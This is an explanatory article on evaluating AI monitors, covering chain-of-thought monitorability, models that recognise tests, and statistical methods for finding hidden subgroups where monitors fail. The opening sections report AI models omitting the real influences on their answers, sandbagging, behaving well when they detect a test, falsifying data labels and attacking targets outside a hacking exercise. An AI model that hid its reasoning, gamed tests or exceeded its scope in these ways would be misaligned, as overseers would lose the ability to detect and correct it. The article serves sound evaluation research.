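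The calculation also fails when the hint has no effect. In about half of the questions, the hinted answer will then be slightly more common with the hint purely by chance, and a monitor that correctly reports no influence will score zero on those questions. Guan and colleagues encountered this problem in a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately gives wrong answers. Late in a training run, the hints had almost stopped working, so the score reflected mostly noise. The score seemed to fall, which made it look as if the model had begun to hide its reasons.

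The team now runs each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. It uses 60 percent of the runs to decide whether the hint had a real effect and the rest to calculate the score. It reports nothing if fewer than 10 percent of the questions qualify, and too few qualify in the late part of the training run.

### When the answer depends on the reasoning

One explanation for omissions is that the model reaches its answer first and then writes the reasoning to justify it. If so, the omissions should disappear on questions the model can't answer without written reasoning. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* and found that the omissions often remain.

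The researchers gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, patient records and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They kept only cases in which the model gave the correct diagnosis a probability below 1 percent when forced to answer immediately. Then they deleted one sentence at a time, such as the one stating the patient's sex, and sampled at least 1,000 responses to see how often the model still reached the correct diagnosis.

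The patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct answers, and an entry about the thyroid drug thyroxine influenced at least 24 percent. The reasoning almost never cited either as a reason, so both had a credited hit rate close to zero. Another language model judged whether the reasoning used each item, and its judgments matched the team's labels 93 to 95 percent of the time.

The reasoning might have been necessary for something else, such as converting laboratory units, while the patient's sex affected only the final step. To check, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written without the sentence and found the point where the model settled on an answer. They then inserted the sentence into the record, kept the reasoning fixed and measured how much the answer changed. It changed by only about 7 percent of the full effect for sex and 14 percent for the thyroxine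 entry. Most of the sentence's influence therefore came through changes in the reasoning, which still did not mention it.

The result varied by item and task. With records covering 48 diseases, the model also failed to report the influence of sex and age. When it guessed an athlete's sport from details such as height and country, its one apparent failure to report an influence was not statistically significant.

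These tasks are harmless, and the largest model the team tested had 31 billion parameters. Bürger and colleagues suggest that a monitor will succeed when the thing it looks for takes many consecutive steps of reasoning to work out. A patient's sex can affect a diagnosis without any such steps, but a model probably could not devise a complicated plan to cheat without them. If they are right, reasoning monitors are better suited to detecting elaborate misbehaviour than simple biases, but the team has not tested whether they can detect elaborate misbehaviour.

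### Short reasoning

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report, compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For both models, monitors generally did better when the reasoning was longer. At medium reasoning effort, monitors did worse on Astra than on Sol in almost every task, largely because Astra wrote much less reasoning and sometimes none.

When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, the gap shrank. For longer reasoning, it had largely closed on three tasks: coding problems designed to be impossible without cheating, health questions with missing evidence, and ShadeArena, in which the model carries out a hidden side task. Astra still scored lower on two others, one about destructive actions and one about health questions with a patient's opinion added. The patient's opinion changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent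 justification, as with the patient's sex in the thyroid test.

A model that writes short reasoning more often can score lower overall because of its mix of lengths, even if the monitor does equally well on both models at every length. An operator who will run Astra at medium effort needs the score at medium effort, because the monitor will be reading that reasoning. A researcher who wants to know whether Astra leaves out reasons that Sol would have written has to compare passages of equal length.

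Whether Astra scored above or below Sol also depended on what the monitor could see. Astra scored lower when the monitor had the reasoning alone or the full record of reasoning and actions, but higher when it had only the actions and final answers. On the health questions that included a patient's opinion, for example, Astra mentioned the opinion less clearly than Sol in its reasoning but more often in its final answer. An operator who read only the reasoning scores would miss the improvement in the final answers.

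### What a single monitorability score leaves out

A score that multiplies the hit rate by the share of harmless runs not flagged can't show which of the two is low. A monitor that catches 95 percent of events but flags 21 percent of harmless runs scores 0.75, the same as one that catches 75 percent and never raises a false alarm. On a million harmless runs, the first monitor would raise 210,000 false alarms.

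Some researchers report only the credited hit rate. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses it as its measure for intervention tests, averaged over questions where the intervention had an effect. Bürger and colleagues also use it alone, because they doubt that these tests provide reliable harmless cases. A hint can influence the reasoning without producing the hinted answer, and the test would then count a monitor's correct detection of that influence as a false alarm. But they acknowledge that without a false alarm rate, a model could get a perfect score by naming every item in the prompt as a reason.

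The score also depends on which model does the monitoring. Fu and colleagues had three monitors judge the same reasoning from three models on twelve intervention tasks. They scored the monitors from 0 to 100 with a version of g-mean² that counts false alarms only in runs with the added information.

| Model that wrote the reasoning | Qwen3-32B as monitor | Llama 3.3 70B as monitor | GPT-OSS-120B as monitor |
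|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69 | 60 | 76 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69 | 60 | 74 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 43 | 48 | 46 |

The smallest Qwen model leads Mistral by 12 points with one monitor and by 30 with another. GPT-OSS-120B is the best monitor for both Qwen models but not for Mistral, so evaluators can't correct for the monitor by adding a constant. A published score describes a monitored model paired with a specific monitor, and it may not hold once an operator replaces the monitor.

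Averages over tasks hide even larger differences. Fu and colleagues trained the models to explain how added information affected their answers. One training method raised Qwen3.5-9B's average score by 2 to 4 points, depending on the monitor, but raised its score on the deception task by more than 35 points. A 35-point gain on one of twelve tasks adds 2.9 points to the average. With two of the three monitors, the overall average rose by less than 2.9 points, so the average score on the other eleven tasks must have fallen.

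The choice between the upper and lower limit can reverse a conclusion. After another kind of training, the smallest Qwen model's score on logic questions with a suggested answer rose by 12 points using the upper limit and fell by 6 using the lower one. Evaluators can't tell from those figures whether the monitor got better at detecting answers caused by the suggestion.

Some differences in score come from mistakes in the reference labels or from the monitor's limited view. When OpenAI's staff read the runs from a task about asking for the user's consent, most of the apparent misses were disagreements between the monitor and the grader. In some of these cases, the user had approved in a later message that was not available to a monitor given only the reasoning. On the impossible coding problems, Sol lost points because its reasoning described trying shortcuts and then reversing them, and the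 monitor did not count these runs as harmless, as the grader had.

### Tests that a model may recognise

A behavioural test puts a model in a staged situation and records what it does. Developers use the share of runs with misbehaviour as a signal of how the model will act in real use. This signal can change with an operating condition that evaluators can't observe directly, which is whether the model identifies the situation as a test. Evaluators therefore search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and group the runs by whether such remarks appear.

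OpenAI did this in a simulation of its own engineers' work. It took 54,218 past tasks from its coding tool, removed the last step of each conversation, and had Astra and Sol each regenerate that step while another language model simulated the tools. A monitor then graded any misbehaviour by severity. Severity 3 meant actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

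| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Runs flagged at severity 3 or higher | 34 (0.063%) | 73 (0.135%) |
| Runs in which the reasoning showed awareness of a test | 9.6% | 2.8% |

Astra received 53 percent fewer serious flags than the other model, but it also wrote more than three times as often about being tested. OpenAI repeated the comparison on the tasks where neither model had shown any sign of test awareness. Astra still received about 57 percent fewer flags, so the runs with visible awareness did not produce the difference. The exact percentage is uncertain because there were only 34 flags to begin with.

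Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by offering malicious code to open-source projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

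Astra often wrote that the environment might be simulated, and it was. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the 60 runs make it look more dangerous than it would be in real use. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers stated that parts of a real environment were simulated and then exceeded their permitted scope. A model that wrongly believes it is in a test could do real damage, so evaluators can't simply discard the runs in which a model mentions a test.

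### Awareness that the model does not write down

Grouping runs by whether the model writes that it is being tested can't separate runs where it hasn't recognised the test from runs where it has but doesn't say so. Suppose a model recognises 30 percent of its tests but says so in only 10 percent. It never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves in 2 percent of the other runs.

| Group | Share of runs | Misbehaviour rate |
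|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 1.40% |
| Awareness written down | 10% | 0% |
| No sign of awareness | 90% | 1.56% |
| Truly unaware | 70% | 2.00% |

The evaluator can calculate only the first three rows. Removing the runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested raises the estimate from 1.40 to 1.56 percent, about a quarter of the way to the correct figure. If the model recognised the same tests but never wrote that it had, grouping the runs this way would not change the estimate.

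The same reasoning gives a rough check on OpenAI's comparison. Suppose Astra and Sol misbehave equally often when they believe a task is real and never misbehave when they recognise a test. Suppose also that Sol never recognises a test without saying so in writing. Astra would then have to recognise 57 percent of the remaining tasks as tests, without writing that it had, to produce the whole 57 percent drop.

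That seems unlikely because the simulation was so realistic. When OpenAI asked Sol to pick the real run from a pair, Sol chose the simulated Astra run 42.6 percent of the time; 50 percent would mean it could not tell them apart. OpenAI considers this figure more informative about awareness than the written remarks. Still, a smaller amount of silent recognition could explain part of the drop.

The monitor's misses could explain another part of the measured 53 percent reduction in serious misbehaviour from Sol to Astra, because it used the models' reasoning to detect misbehaviour and Astra's reasoning is less informative. If it detected 80 percent of Sol's serious misbehaviour and 60 percent of Astra's, the true counts would be about 91 and 57 runs, a reduction of 38 percent.

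Awareness was much more common in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, ran Astra in six of these tests. In one, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Across the six tests, Astra's reasoning showed awareness in 41.1 percent of runs at the second-highest effort setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. GPT-5.5, an older model, showed awareness in 27.7 percent of runs at the second-highest setting. Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it could not group Sol's runs by awareness. Because Astra showed awareness so often and the time for testing was short, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment.

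The rate may rise from 41.1 to 50.6 percent because Astra recognises more tests at higher effort. Or Astra may recognise just as many at lower effort but write less, and so mention fewer of them. If so, the "no sign of awareness" group at lower effort includes runs in which Astra recognised the test but didn't mention it. Runs with no written reasoning always fall into this group, whether or not Astra recognised the test.

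OpenAI also uses a monitor to look for a narrower sign, which it calls oversight gaming. These are runs in which the model behaved well and its reasoning suggests that it did so because of the test. This is closer to what evaluators need to know than whether the model mentioned testing. But it also depends on the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI warns may not remain legible as training continues.

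### A fault present in every run

Grouping can reveal a condition only if the condition varies between cases. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) describe a case where it did not. They monitored an AI system that works through a company's documents in several stages to support an audit. They created ten documents for each of 120 fictional manufacturers. For 100 of the companies, they also made a second version of the documents with one planted error, such as a wrong total or dates in an impossible order, giving 220 runs in total.

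The system had two faults that the team knew about. The extraction stage treated every document as an invoice, and the comparison stage never received any other documents to compare. The system passed every document. The team's monitors tracked signs of trouble in the processing, such as missing data and unusual delays, rather than searching for accounting errors. One monitor raised an average of 45.7 warnings per run, with a standard deviation of only 1.0. Across the 100 pairs, the warnings from runs with a planted error were indistinguishable from those from clean runs.

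Boston and colleagues planted five types of error at four levels of difficulty, but grouping the runs by type or difficulty could not have helped, because the same faults affected every group. The nearly constant number of warnings was a better clue. Engineers could confirm it by repairing the extraction stage and rerunning the same documents. The team predicts that the warnings would then fall almost to zero but has not tested this.

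Another monitor reported missing documents in every run because of a fault in the test environment. The simulator had counted hidden Mac files as documents, which doubled the expected number from 10 to 20.

The experiment shows that uniform faults can mask errors completely, but not how often this happens in practice. The team deliberately chose a system that could not detect any errors, and four of the five authors work at Reins AI. The team expects complete masking only when a fault affects every document in the same way. If the system cut off only long documents, the monitors could still detect errors in the short ones, and an evaluator who grouped the runs by document length could find the fault.

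## How is a condition found when nobody recorded it?

Investigators can find an unrecorded condition by labeling the validation cases with a longer list of subclasses, reading through the monitor's mistakes for something they have in common, or using an algorithm that sorts the cases into groups with different error rates. Each method has exposed real failures but also misses many. In a test of these sorting algorithms on 1,235 problems, the best one found the hidden group 36 percent of the time. Recording the circumstances of every validation case from the start and comparing the errors afterwards usually takes less work.

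Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who named hidden stratification, tried all three methods on medical X-rays. They call the methods schema completion, error auditing and algorithmic measurement. They found performance differences of up to 20 percent on clinically important groups.

### Labelling more subclasses

In schema completion, an expert lists the subclasses that might matter, labels every test case by subclass, and calculates the error in each one. Only the test set needs these labels, not the much larger training set. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, did this for a neural network that detects hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994.

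| Type of fracture | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 643 | 1.9% |
| Pertrochanteric | 319 | 0.3% |
| Subcapital | 169 | 1.3% |
| Cervical | 81 | 8.9% |
| Subtle, at any location | 38 | 10.0% |

Cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone, made up 13 percent of the total but about 7 of the 12 misses.

A poor result in one subclass can also come from errors in the reference labels. The team trained another network to separate normal from abnormal X-rays of bones and joints. Its AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images showing metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. But the original labels were least reliable for degenerative disease. When a radiologist checked them, only 60 percent of images with the disease had been labeled "abnormal", compared with 92 percent of those with fractures. Some of the network's apparent mistakes may therefore have been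 correct answers, so an evaluator should check the labels in a subclass with poor results before concluding that the monitor is at fault.

The main weakness of schema completion is that the list contains only the properties its author thought of. The list can also go out of date, for example when a new treatment leaves marks on the images. Labelling everything soon becomes impractical, because ten yes-or-no properties define 1,024 combinations.

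### Reading through the mistakes

An auditor starts from the monitor's errors instead of a list of conditions. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this with a detector of collapsed lungs, using a public archive of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the false alarms and misses and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. He then labelled every collapsed-lung case in the test set by whether it had a drain.

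The detector's AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUC was still 0.87 because 80 percent of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain. The detector had apparently learned to recognise the treatment as well as the disease, so it performed worse on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

The radiologist had to label the detected cases too, because a feature that is common among the misses can be just as common among the detected cases. Suppose 60 of 100 missed cases have no drain. If 60 percent of the detected cases also have no drain, the drain is irrelevant, but if only 15 percent have none, its absence is a strong clue to why cases are missed.

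Auditing takes less work than labelling every possible subclass, but it depends on someone recognising the pattern. That can be hard when the group is rare, because it may account for only two or three of several hundred mistakes. An auditor also can't find a condition, such as room temperature, that left no trace in the stored data.

### Clustering the monitor's internal features

Clustering algorithms do not need a list of subclasses or someone to spot the pattern in advance. Most of them use the features that a neural network computes from each case, which are a list of numbers like a language model's activations. The algorithm groups cases with similar features into clusters, and the evaluator compares the clusters' error rates.

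Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means, a standard method that divides cases into k clusters so that each case is close to its cluster's average. They divided the images of collapsed lungs into two to five clusters and looked for a pair with very different error rates. Drains appeared in 17 percent of the images in the high-error cluster and 84 percent of those in the low-error cluster. Someone comparing the two sets of images would have a good chance of noticing the drains. The method failed on the bone and joint X-rays, where hardware appeared in 29 percent of the high-error cluster and 26 percent of the low-error one.

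*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea into a method called George. It takes the features from the network's second-to-last layer, compresses them to fewer numbers, and clusters each class separately. Ordinary clustering often merged small groups into larger ones, so George makes extra clusters and then discards those that aren't clearly separate from their neighbours.

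The team also argues that the method should work because the network's answer depends only on its features. If two groups had the same distribution of features, the network would make the same share of mistakes in both. So if the error rates differ, the features must differ too, and more clearly when the gap in error is larger. The features therefore contain information that distinguishes the groups, though a clustering algorithm may not find it.

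Sohoni and colleagues tested George on image collections with known subclasses, but hid those subclasses from the method. The table compares the network's accuracy in the worst cluster with its accuracy in the worst true subclass.

| Task | Overall | Worst cluster | Worst true subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird or water bird | 97.3% | 76.8% | 63.3% |
| Blond or not blond | 95.7% | 56.7% | 40.3% |
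| Handwritten digit below five or not | 98.2% | 92.3% | 93.9% |

An evaluator without subclass labels would learn from the clusters that the first two networks have a serious problem, but would underestimate it because the clusters mix subclasses. The second network does badly on blond men, who make up 6 percent of the blond faces. George always produced a cluster containing at least 88 percent of the blond men, but they could make up as little as 14 percent of that cluster. The other faces lowered the cluster's error rate, and a person looking through it would see mostly women and might not realise what was wrong.

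Features from a different network, pretrained on a very large collection of images, gave a much purer cluster, in which at least 93 percent of the images showed blond men. The same features worked less well on the other tasks, so an evaluator may have to try several sets of features.

In a test of telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones in images, George also found a group that was not among the supplied subclasses. Many benign images contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. The AUC was 0.957 overall and 0.922 without the patched images. In 70 percent of runs, George split the images without patches into smaller clusters. In one of these, at least 77 percent of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7 percent in every other cluster. The AUC for the biopsied lesions was 0.875. A clinic that set one threshold from the overall results would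 miss more cancers than it intended among these lesions, which doctors also find hardest to diagnose.

### Putting a group into words

A cluster is only a set of cases, but an engineer needs a description of the condition, such as "photographs taken in snow", to collect more data on it or restrict the monitor's use.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, automated this step. Their method, also called Domino, has three stages:

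1. It converts each image to a list of numbers using a network trained on images with captions. The same network converts text to numbers in such a way that a picture of snow and the word "snow" end up close together.
2. It sorts the images into groups that are similar in three respects, namely their content, their correct label and the monitor's prediction. Images of snow that the monitor gets wrong can then form a separate group from images of snow that it gets right.
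3. It finds phrases whose numbers are close to those of the group, and offers them as descriptions.

To measure how often this works, the team created 1,235 test problems from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each contained a known group on which a model performed badly for one of three reasons: the group was rare in the training data, many of its labels were wrong, or the model had learned to rely on something that usually accompanies the right answer, as with the chest drains. Domino identified the group in 36 percent of the problems, compared with at most 23 percent for earlier methods. Where the team tested Domino's descriptions, it produced the group's exact name in 35 percent of settings.

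Given these figures, a search with no result is weak evidence that no group exists. The figures also depend on a generous measure. The team counted how many of the ten cases that most clearly belonged to each proposed group came from the true group, so a method can do well even if the rest of its group is a mixture. According to *GH-ESD* (2025), which extends the search to individual objects within images, earlier studies mostly used this measure because the share of the true group recovered depends heavily on how proposed groups are matched to true ones. *CB-SLICE* (2026) adds a measure that covers the whole proposed group.

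### How often people draw the right conclusion

Most tests of these algorithms compare the proposed groups with known ones. In practice, a person looks at a group, decides what its members have in common and acts on that belief. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether such beliefs are correct.

In one study, researchers trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs, then used two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, to propose groups of images in which it missed the object. They also made comparison groups from randomly chosen misses. Fifteen computer science students each looked at twelve groups of 20 images, without knowing where the groups came from, and described the kind of image on which they thought the network did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza".

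Johnson and colleagues then searched for new images that fitted each description and measured the network's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on images of the object in general. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
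| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random misses | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and the random misses was statistically significant. Looking at random misses, with no algorithm, gave the right answer 35 percent of the time.

The students could not tell which groups to trust. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted a student's description, the description was correct 60 percent of the time, almost the same as the 61 percent for all groups from the two algorithms. The three students who saw the same group all agreed on its meaning in only a quarter of cases and gave three different descriptions in 30 percent.

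A convincing group can mislead because of how the algorithms choose images. Suppose a network misses 10 percent of trains overall and the same share at dusk, 20 of 200. An algorithm that looks for similar images with many errors might collect 15 of those 20 misses and five of the correctly recognised dusk trains. A person who saw this group, with three-quarters of its trains missed, would wrongly conclude that the network does worse at dusk, because the algorithm left out the other 175 dusk trains that the network recognised.

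After writing down the description, an engineer can guard against this as Johnson and colleagues did, by collecting fresh cases that fit the description without checking whether the monitor got them right, then measuring the error on those cases.

### Searching tables of recorded variables

Some validation data come with dozens of recorded variables, such as age, site and type of device, but nobody knows which combination matters. Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining*, describe a systematic search. A program tries every variable and every possible dividing point, for example age 60, and calculates

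s = (difference in performance between the two sides)² / (variance of that difference)

The program splits the cases at the point where s is largest, then repeats the search within each part. This produces a tree with branches such as "over 60, and a current smoker". Because the search will always find some difference, the program then removes branches whose differences don't also appear in data held back from the search. The evaluator should measure the error in the final groups on separate data too, because the figures used to choose the groups will exaggerate the differences between them.

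Zhang and colleagues simulated data sets of 1,000 cases to see how often the tree is right. The most cautious version of the method correctly reported no groups in 97.8 percent of runs when there were none. When one variable raised the mean squared error from 1 to 2.25, it found the correct division in 95.7 percent of runs. But when two variables formed four groups with mean squared errors of 4, 5, 5 and 8, it recovered all four in only 3.2 percent of runs. It usually failed because it stopped dividing too early. A less cautious setting raised the success rate to 8.6 percent, but about 40 percent of its trees used an irrelevant variable.

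The team also applied the method to a model that predicts lung cancer within six years, using data on 48,909 people from a US screening trial. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different random divisions of the data. The tree had no branches in 70 percent of the repetitions, which is some evidence that the model ranks people about equally well across the groups the tree could form. However, the search used only the variables that the model uses, such as age and smoking history, so it could not have found a failure that depended on exposure to asbestos, which the trial did not record.

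### Local AUC

A tree has to cut the data into separate groups, and each cut leaves fewer cases for the next comparison. Ren, Győrffy-Kerekes and colleagues (2026), in *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional*, avoid this by calculating a separate AUC for each person from the whole data set, giving more weight to similar people. The weight of another person is

w = (1 − d)¹⁵

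where d is the average difference between the two people across all recorded variables, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a d of 0.1 has a weight of 0.21, and someone with a d of 0.3 has a weight of only 0.005. Each pair of an event and a harmless case counts in proportion to the product of their weights. A second model then learns to predict this local AUC from the recorded variables, which lets the evaluator see where it is low.

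Ren and colleagues tested the method on PREVENT, a formula that US doctors use to estimate the risk of heart disease and stroke. They fitted the second model to part of a national health survey and used it to divide the remaining people into two halves. The ordinary AUC for death from cardiovascular disease was 0.88 in the half where they expected PREVENT to do well. For the other half, their table gives 0.78 but their discussion gives 0.73. The same division worked on 355,122 people in the UK Biobank, a separate health study, where the AUCs were 0.761 and 0.708. This test on people from another country is stronger evidence than most of these methods have. Age had the largest influence, and PREVENT did worse for older people.

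A low local AUC does not always mean the model is wrong. In one simulation, Ren and colleagues evaluated a model that matched the process that generated the data, yet the method still split the data into halves with AUCs of 0.88 and 0.69. The weaker half contained the people with middling scores, among whom events and harmless cases were hard to tell apart even with a correct model. If everyone in a group has a true risk of about 10 percent, no formula can rank them well. To check for this, the evaluator can calculate the AUC the group would have if every predicted risk were correct. If the observed AUC is much lower, the model is wrong for this group. If the two are similar, ranking its members better may require information that nobody has collected.

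### Predicting a missing label

Sometimes the evaluator suspects a condition, such as poor image quality, but has recorded it for only a few cases. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) propose CAPRA, a method for medical images. A model estimates from each image how likely each value of a suspected condition is, for example a 70 percent chance that the quality is "fair". The team uses a small labelled set to correct these probabilities, then groups the unlabelled images by the corrected estimates. On retinal photographs, most of the benefit came from increasing the labelled share from 2 to 5 percent.

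The team compared the estimated groups with the true values of the condition most closely linked to failure in each collection. That condition was age for the retinal photographs, position on the body for the skin lesions, and the direction of the X-ray beam for the chest images. The table also gives the performance gap between groups, in percentage points.

| Images | Agreement with the true groups | Gap between true groups | Gap between estimated groups |
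|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | 83.3% | 4.9 | 19.0 |
| Skin lesions | 81.7% | 33.4 | 10.8 |
| Chest X-rays | 70.5% | 6.3 | 22.5 |

On the first two collections, groups based on the images alone, without named conditions, agreed with the true groups in less than 40 percent of cases. CAPRA's groups were much better, but the gap measured with them was still wrong. It was about four times its true size on the retinal photographs and one-third of its true size on the skin lesions.

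Mistakes in the estimated labels can make the difference between two conditions look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose a detector misses 40 percent of disease in blurred photographs and 10 percent in sharp ones, that the two are equally common, and that the estimate of sharpness is right 80 percent of the time. If the estimate's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, the miss rate will be 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34 percent in the group labelled "blurred" and 16 percent in the group labelled "sharp". The gap shrinks from 30 points to 18. But if the images that confuse the detector also tend to be labelled "blurred", whether they are blurred or not, the gap can grow. An evaluator can use estimated labels to decide which condition to investigate, but needs true labels to measure its effect.

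Li and colleagues caution that the estimates are not a substitute for real records and that they have tested the method on few outside data sets. The method also can't reveal a condition nobody has thought of, because someone has to name each condition and label some examples of it.

### Recording the circumstances of every case

Evaluators can avoid much of this work by recording the circumstances when they collect the data. For a physical sensor, these might include the date and time, temperature, humidity, light, load, battery level, device model and operator. For a monitor of a language model, they might include the prompt's length, language and source, the number of turns, the share of misspelt words and the length of the written reasoning.

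If the monitor reports a measurement, the evaluator plots its signed error against each recorded variable and looks for a slope or a step. If the monitor raises flags, the evaluator sorts the true events by each recorded variable, divides them into groups of equal size and plots the miss rate in each group. The evaluator then does the same for the false alarm rate among the harmless cases.

A plot of the errors alone can also show that the records are missing a condition. The refrigerator sensor has opposite biases in dry and humid air, so its errors would form a peak on each side of zero. An engineer who had never thought of humidity would still see that the readings came from two different situations. If the log contains dates, the engineer could compare them with weather records. An easily logged variable can stand in for one that is harder to log, as the time of day does for darkness.

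In a worked example from *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) asked a language model 160 questions about codes hidden in linked tables. They recorded five yes-or-no properties of each question, along with five combinations of those properties. The model got 58 questions wrong. It failed 65 percent of the questions that required three lookups from one table to another, compared with 7.5 percent of those that required only one. The team had built in this difficulty to see whether the procedure would find it.

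They used half of the questions to choose promising properties and the other half to check them. They reported a property only if the error rates in the second half differed in the same direction as in the first, and by at least 10 percentage points. Six of the ten properties passed. For the number of lookups, the gap was 67 points in the first half and 48 in the second. This check was one of several precautions against patterns that arise by chance when testing many properties.

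Even a confirmed property may not be what causes the errors. Questions that combined three lookups with flattened table formatting had an error rate of 57.5 percent, against 29.2 percent for all other questions, so the combination passed the check. But the team's figures imply that the model failed 72.5 percent of the three-lookup questions without flattened formatting. The formatting therefore did not make these questions harder, and the combination passed only because it included the three lookups. Comparing cases that match in every other recorded property helps to expose irrelevant ones, although only a further test can establish the cause.

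The team tried 7 properties on one public collection of questions and 41 on another, and none passed the first stage. The model's mistakes may still have followed a pattern, because the samples contained only 150 and 115 questions. In simulations of the same size, the procedure confirmed a real difference of 15 percentage points less than 10 percent of the time.

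## How can one tell whether the condition causes the error?

The most reliable test is to change only the condition, keep each case otherwise the same, and see whether the error changes. A difference in error between groups is weaker evidence, because the groups may also differ in case difficulty, label quality or some other condition. The way an evaluator forms the groups or collects the labels can even make a difference appear where none exists.

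### Groups that differ in difficulty

Suppose a program that detects tumours misses 10 percent of them on images from scanner A and 25 percent on images from scanner B, but the difference is due to tumour size, not the scanner. On either scanner, the program misses 5 percent of large tumours and 30 percent of small ones. Large tumours make up 80 percent of the tumours on scanner A and 20 percent on scanner B, perhaps because B is in a screening clinic. These proportions produce the overall miss rates (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10, and 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 30 = 25), so replacing scanner B would not lower the miss rate.

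Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even a model that makes the best possible use of its inputs will usually perform differently across groups, because the groups differ in their risk factors or in how common the outcome is. To check whether a known difference explains a gap, they compare a group's result with the result for all cases, reweighted to resemble that group. For scanner B, each tumour's weight is the share of tumours of that size that came from B. If the scanners supplied equally many tumours, the weight is 0.2 for large tumours and 0.8 for small ones. The weighted miss rate over all tumours is then 25 percent, the same as scanner B's own rate, so size explains the whole gap. If B's own rate had been 35 percent, size would have left 10 points unexplained.

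The method can only account for variables that the evaluator included. A gap that it explains may still be worth fixing. For example, the program may do badly on small tumours because its developers trained it on very few of them. Pfohl and colleagues warn that reweighting can't distinguish a poorly trained model from the best possible one.

Another test used US census data, with models that predicted people's income and whether they had public health insurance. Recorded characteristics explained more of the differences between racial and ethnic groups for income than for insurance. For insurance, adding race and ethnicity to the model improved predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that people with the same recorded characteristics differed in a way the data did not record.

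### Simpson's paradox

A difference in mix can reverse a comparison between two monitors. Suppose a company uses monitor A on its coding assistant and monitor B on its chatbot, and tests each on 1,000 attacks from the product it monitors.

| Attacks | Missed by monitor A | Missed by monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 of 200 (5%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Long | 240 of 800 (30%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
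| All | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) |

Monitor A does better than the other monitor on both short and long attacks but worse overall, because it was tested mostly on long attacks, which are harder for both monitors. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) points out that the paradox comes from an unequal distribution of the totals, not a logical contradiction.

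To choose a monitor for a product, the company needs the grouped figures. On the chatbot's attacks, monitor A would miss 10 percent and B would miss 16 percent. On the coding assistant's attacks, A would miss 25 percent and B would miss 34 percent. The pooled figures show what share of attacks currently gets through in each product, which the company might use to decide where to add human reviewers.

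Monitor B could also be the better one with the same counts. Suppose the company had sent attacks to A or B at random, so that each received 800 long ones, and that B's software cut 600 of its long attacks into short pieces before reading them. The cutting is then part of how B works, and a comparison by the length of the text B reads would ignore its benefit. The pooled figures include that benefit, and they show that B lets fewer attacks through. (The company might do better still by cutting up the prompts for monitor A.) Since the counts are the same in both scenarios, an evaluator can't choose between the grouped and pooled figures without knowing how the cases came to be in their groups.

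The best-known real example is admission to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. According to *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022), the university accepted 44 percent of men and 35 percent of women, but most of the departments in the paper's example accepted women at a higher rate than men. Men and women had applied to different departments. The departmental figures are the right ones for checking whether admissions staff favoured men among their applicants, but they can't show whether something earlier, such as advice at school, had steered women away from departments that were easier to enter.

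An evaluator can prevent the reversal by running both monitors on the same cases. A given group then has the same weight in both monitors' pooled miss rates, so a monitor that does better in every group must do better overall. The same is true of the false alarm rate and bias, but not of AUC or precision. AUC can still reverse because it compares cases from different groups. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, can reverse because its weights depend on how many flags each monitor raises in each group. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) describes a related problem in language processing, where one model can score better than another when a metric is averaged over individual samples but worse when the same metric is computed once over the whole data set.

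### Proxies

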